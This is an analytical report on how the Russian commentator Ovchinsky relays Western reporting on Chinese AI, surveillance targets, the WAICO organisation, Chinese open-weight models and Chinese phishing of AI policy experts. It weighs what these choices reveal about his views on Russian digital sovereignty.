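The 90 per cent target Ovchinsky cites is a slogan about AI adoption and does not mean that nine in ten Chinese people will be under AI surveillance by 2030. His post says that AI tools and agents are to penetrate 90 per cent of Chinese society by that year, though he also relays that the government has not explained how it will measure this. VandeHei gives the figure as 90 per cent of the economy. A MERICS analysis of China's plans for the next five years describes the target as 90 per cent "penetration" for AI devices, agents and applications, after 70 per cent by 2027 and before ubiquitous use by 2035. MERICS regards these numbers as signals to party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

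### Agreement or notice

A single search for posts by Ovchinsky on Chinese cameras, police AI or monitoring found only the 26 September digest, though others may exist. For now, any conclusion about his view of Chinese surveillance depends on how one interprets his decision to choose, translate and sign another person's article.

Ovchinsky can fairly be read as finding Wang's report broadly accurate. He writes that she "shows" how Xi's wish is coming true. A writer who thought her account was American slander would have chosen another verb, especially in Zavtra, which readily attacks the Western press.

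Ovchinsky could accept the report as accurate without sharing its worries. Wang's American readers may find the line about citizens' feelings sinister, while a Zavtra reader who wants a strong state may see it as proof of competence. Ovchinsky did not say how his readers should take it.

His other choices also suggest that the digests are not a statement of his own beliefs. In September he relayed the OpenAI president's view that human-level AI had arrived, and in October he relayed Kinstler's suspicion of technology leaders who claim to know the future. Both would be hard to endorse without some explanation. On China, *Китай строит новый глобальный порядок в сфере ИИ* ("China is building a new global order in AI") reports Xi's promise to help developing countries, while *Китайская разведка активизировала кибервойну* ("Chinese intelligence has stepped up its cyberwar") presents Beijing as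 an aggressor. The second headline is firmer than its source, the security company Proofpoint, which linked the hackers to Beijing's interests but did not say whether they had broken into any account.

SecurityLab's Russian retelling of the New York Times is openly disapproving. Its writer describes "total" surveillance and foreigners under a "digital microscope", and calls the fight against crime and terrorism a pretext. Ovchinsky's post has none of that language, and none of Zhukov's enthusiasm for Chinese methods. It is more likely that he thought Russians ought to know about Xi's programme than that he wanted to promote the Chinese model. He also kept the sentence about watching citizens, which a promoter could easily have dropped.

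## China, the United States and Russian digital sovereignty

Russian politicians usually discuss where the country gets its AI as a matter of digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the networks, data, software and AI on which it depends. Six searches under the Russian terms for digital and technological sovereignty found no article or interview in which Ovchinsky, a retired police general who writes about AI for Zavtra, discusses either. The search was short and left out his books and earlier articles, so he may well have written about the subject elsewhere. The remaining evidence is a handful of digest posts from 2026 that touch on the question and one interview in which he gives his own views.

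### What Moscow wants to control

Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, told a Russian-African media forum on 28 October 2026 that digital sovereignty was becoming one of the main conditions of a state's independence. According to Life.ru, he said it was no longer enough for a country to secure its own food, energy and financial infrastructure.

Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's committee on information policy, thinks Russia has already achieved digital sovereignty. In July he told Vesti, a state news site, that Russia's national messaging service was the "last brick". He said Apple was behaving aggressively towards the service.

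Alexander Safonov, a professor at the government's Financial University, gave a more exact criterion for sovereignty while parliament was considering a bill that defines "sovereign" AI. He told Vesti that all the key elements of such a model must be on Russian territory, so that nobody can switch it off. He did not think the make of the chips was the problem. He said Russian developers who use open-source code should prefer code from friendly states.

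A Russian data centre running a Chinese model on foreign chips could pass Safonov's test. Its owners would be safe from a sudden disconnection, but they would still depend on others to sell newer chips and publish newer models. If Russia is as far behind as Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, it would mostly be choosing whose technology to rely on, and China is the obvious supplier among friendly states.

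### The Soviet system that Russia gave up

Ovchinsky recalled Kuznetsov's management system in a September interview with the nationalist channel Tsargrad. He said that he already knew the words "artificial intelligence" in those days, because people there talked of nothing else, and that "we had all of it".

Ovchinsky comes closest to naming who threatens Russia's technological independence when he explains why the Soviet Union never adopted the system. He blames Western pressure, but also a Soviet leadership that gave in before it was forced to. Tsargrad's account seems to have been more dramatic, since the URL of its article, which Life.ru links to, mentions a CIA agent giving orders to Gorbachev. An editor may have chosen those words, so they are poor evidence of what Ovchinsky believes.

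The Soviet Union did have serious AI research. TechInsider's *Искусственный интеллект в СССР* ("Artificial intelligence in the USSR"), an undated popular history, follows it from the years when AI counted as "pseudoscience" to international conferences and ideas that are still in use. One of these ideas, the support vector machine, is a way to sort data into classes and has its roots in Soviet mathematics. But this work does not establish that Kuznetsov's system would have worked. A trial record could help settle that if it showed what the system controlled and whether it did better than the planners it was meant to help. There may be no such record if the leadership blocked the system before adopting it.

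Ovchinsky is a reasonable witness to the excitement around Kuznetsov, but a much weaker one on whether the system was ahead of foreign work, because a Soviet police researcher in 1988 had little chance of knowing what American or Chinese laboratories were doing in secret. He was also comparing the countries at that time, and did not claim that Russia leads today.

Life.ru illustrated its article on Soviet superiority in AI with a picture that its editors made using ChatGPT, an American model. The site receives financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development. The picture is a small but fair example of the dependence that Oreshkin and Boyarsky want to end.

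### Russia in a Chinese organisation

China has offered other countries a different way out of dependence on the United States. Ovchinsky's post of 19 July covers the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched on 16 July with 29 member countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. On 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance at the event, which began in 2018.

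Xi told the conference that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity" and that unequal access to it could create "new historical injustices". He promised training and cooperation centres for countries in the BRICS group, South-East Asia, Latin America and Africa. Without naming the United States, he criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above everyone else's. He also wanted people to keep control of AI systems and asked states to set up early warning and emergency response mechanisms.

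The post also mentions Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, and a separate American statement on the opportunities of AI that 35 countries have joined. Comparing 35 with 29 is a poor guide to who is winning, because endorsing a statement may commit a government to less than joining an organisation, and neither figure measures chips or skilled engineers.

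Ovchinsky probably did not write most of this text. He usually names a newspaper at the top and does not here, but the text lists Russia among the members of WAICO and describes them as countries friendly to China and its goals. A Russian patriot is unlikely to describe his own country so coolly. The text also introduces WAICO twice, giving the number of members each time, as if he had joined two news reports. The subtitle, about challenging the dominance of the United States, may be his own, though it only sums up the story.

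Joining WAICO may increase Russian control if it gives Russia a real say over technical standards, but if China writes the standards and supplies the models, Russia will have exchanged one foreign rule-maker for another. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, quoted in the post, says China intends to lead the world in both AI technology and AI standards. Ovchinsky relays this without applying it to Russia, though it could easily support a warning about dependence on China.

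### Borrowing a model

The case for borrowing from China is stronger in his post of 21 July, which retells articles from the Washington Post and the New York Times. Customers use a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT through a service that its maker controls. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a company can keep a copy on its own machines and adapt it. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

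American companies had started to use Chinese AI models, mainly to save money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models handled almost half of American traffic in the last week of June 2026, up from 16 per cent at the start of the year. OpenRouter is popular with people who want open models, so the share across all American companies was presumably much lower. Greg Osuri, who founded the cloud company Akash, spent nearly $12,000 on Claude in May, then moved to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

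Osuri's reasons were not only financial. He switched after the American government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable. His worry was similar to Safonov's fear that a foreign power could switch a model off, but Osuri is an American businessman and was worried about his own government. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, and that would matter much more to a Russian company facing sanctions than a lower bill.

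Other Americans saw a danger in Chinese models. AT&T's technology chief refused to use them on national security grounds, and Republican legislators investigated Airbnb and the then owner of the programming company Cursor for using them. Future access to the models was also uncertain. Alibaba had kept some versions of its Qwen model closed, and Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. If Beijing cut off access, a Russian company could keep using the copy it already had, but that copy would soon be outdated.

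All these arguments come from the American newspapers and the people they interviewed. Russian readers learn from Ovchinsky's selection both why Chinese models are attractive and that China might stop sharing them. Both points are useful to Russian policymakers, though he makes no recommendation based on them in his retelling of the debate.

### Chinese spies and a Chinese commentator

China looks much less like a friendly supplier in the post of 5 October, which retells a report by the American security site Nextgov/FCW. Hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department chief economist. They invited AI policy experts to join an advisory committee that did not exist, or to contribute to a supposed Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake OneDrive page designed to steal their Microsoft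 password.

The post also reports that MI5, the British security service, accused a Chinese research institute of paying for academic work useful to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 British academics had contributed to its projects, many perhaps without knowing about the connection. Chinese officials have repeatedly denied state-backed hacking and espionage.

In this account, China threatens Americans, Britons and, to some extent, the Japanese. Russian specialists in export controls or military AI would seem just as interesting to a foreign intelligence service, including a friendly one. But the report Ovchinsky chose is about Western targets, and he does not extend it to Russia.

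Ovchinsky follows the retelling with a comment that he credits to the Chinese AI model DeepSeek rather than to himself. The comment describes the AI race as an active intelligence war that targets people rather than servers. It argues that the hackers are after the experts who shape policy, because stealing a model would be difficult and conspicuous.

Ovchinsky presumably found this analysis worth printing, but he clearly labels it as a machine's, so it should not be attributed to him. His choice of a Chinese chatbot is slightly better evidence of his views, because someone who considered Chinese AI a serious danger to Russian readers would probably not ask it to explain Chinese espionage to them. Still, he may just have enjoyed the irony, and using a convenient chatbot does not amount to recommending that the Russian state rely on one.

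### Whether to leave the future to Silicon Valley

The post of 28 October relays Linda Kinstler's essay and is aimed at American companies. Its subtitle is a question about whether one can give "it" away to Silicon Valley. The Russian pronoun could mean either AI or the future, and Ovchinsky may have added the question himself. It sounds like an argument for sovereignty, and a Zavtra reader would probably answer no and conclude that Russia needs its own AI.

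Kinstler objects instead that Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, present themselves as having special knowledge of the future, which gives them power over what everyone else thinks possible. She cites the philosopher Jonathan White, who calls an open future a "democratic resource" because people need to imagine unlikely alternatives before they can fight for them. The abolitionists, for example, had to believe in a future without slavery. If White is right, moving the power to define the future from Californian executives to Russian officials would not solve the problem, because citizens need a say in it.

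Kinstler also thinks the Cold War drive to measure and predict took influence over public affairs away from ordinary people. Examples of that drive include the scenario planning that Herman Kahn developed at the RAND Corporation to help the US Air Force prepare for nuclear war, and a 1960s commission under the sociologist Daniel Bell that tried to forecast the year 2000. Her objection applies at least as strongly to Kuznetsov's project, which aimed to manage society as well as forecast it. Ovchinsky praised that project in September and relayed Kinstler's essay in October. He may think a Soviet state would have used such power better than American planners did, but he did not say so either time.

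### Owning the data and watching the citizen

Russia often pursues digital sovereignty and social control together. Epifanova and Dietrich (2022), in *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, identify technological independence and control of information as two goals of the policy. They argue that the Russian leadership is trying to secure its own stability by subjugating the IT sector, with fatal results for innovation.

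A state could pursue technological independence without adopting AI-enabled social control. It could own its chips, data centres and models and still require a judge's permission before the police search anyone's records. It could also monitor people effectively with imported cameras and software. Russians can therefore support independence from Apple or OpenAI without supporting a Chinese-style blacklist.

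But control of the infrastructure does make surveillance easier. Suppose a Russian moves her conversations from a foreign messenger to a domestic one. An American company can no longer cut her off, which is what Boyarsky cares about. However, the Russian police no longer have to ask a foreign company that might refuse. They can ask a company that depends on the Russian state for its licence and will find it much harder to refuse. She then relies for protection on the law governing who may read the messages, how long the company keeps them and what happens to an official who abuses them. In their remarks to Vesti, Boyarsky and Safonov focused on foreign interference and did not address surveillance by the Russian state.

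Zhukov explicitly links internet sovereignty to "political AI", but none of the texts by Ovchinsky found for this report does so. Ovchinsky comes closest when he praises Kuznetsov, because the national achievement he misses was a system for managing society. Even there, he mentions only military and economic uses, not scoring or watching individuals. The post of 26 September does mention rivalry with America alongside control of society, but that clause probably comes from the New York Times.

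No passage was found in which Ovchinsky asks for limits on the Russian state's use of data. Xi's remarks on control, which Ovchinsky relayed in July, concern machines escaping human supervision, and Kinstler's criticism concerns private companies. The only limit on Russian officials appears at the end of Life.ru's article about Ovchinsky, where Igor Krasnov, the chairman of the Supreme Court, says that AI would assist Russian judges but would not decide cases. That rule would keep a human responsible for the verdict but would not restrict what the state may collect about the defendant beforehand.
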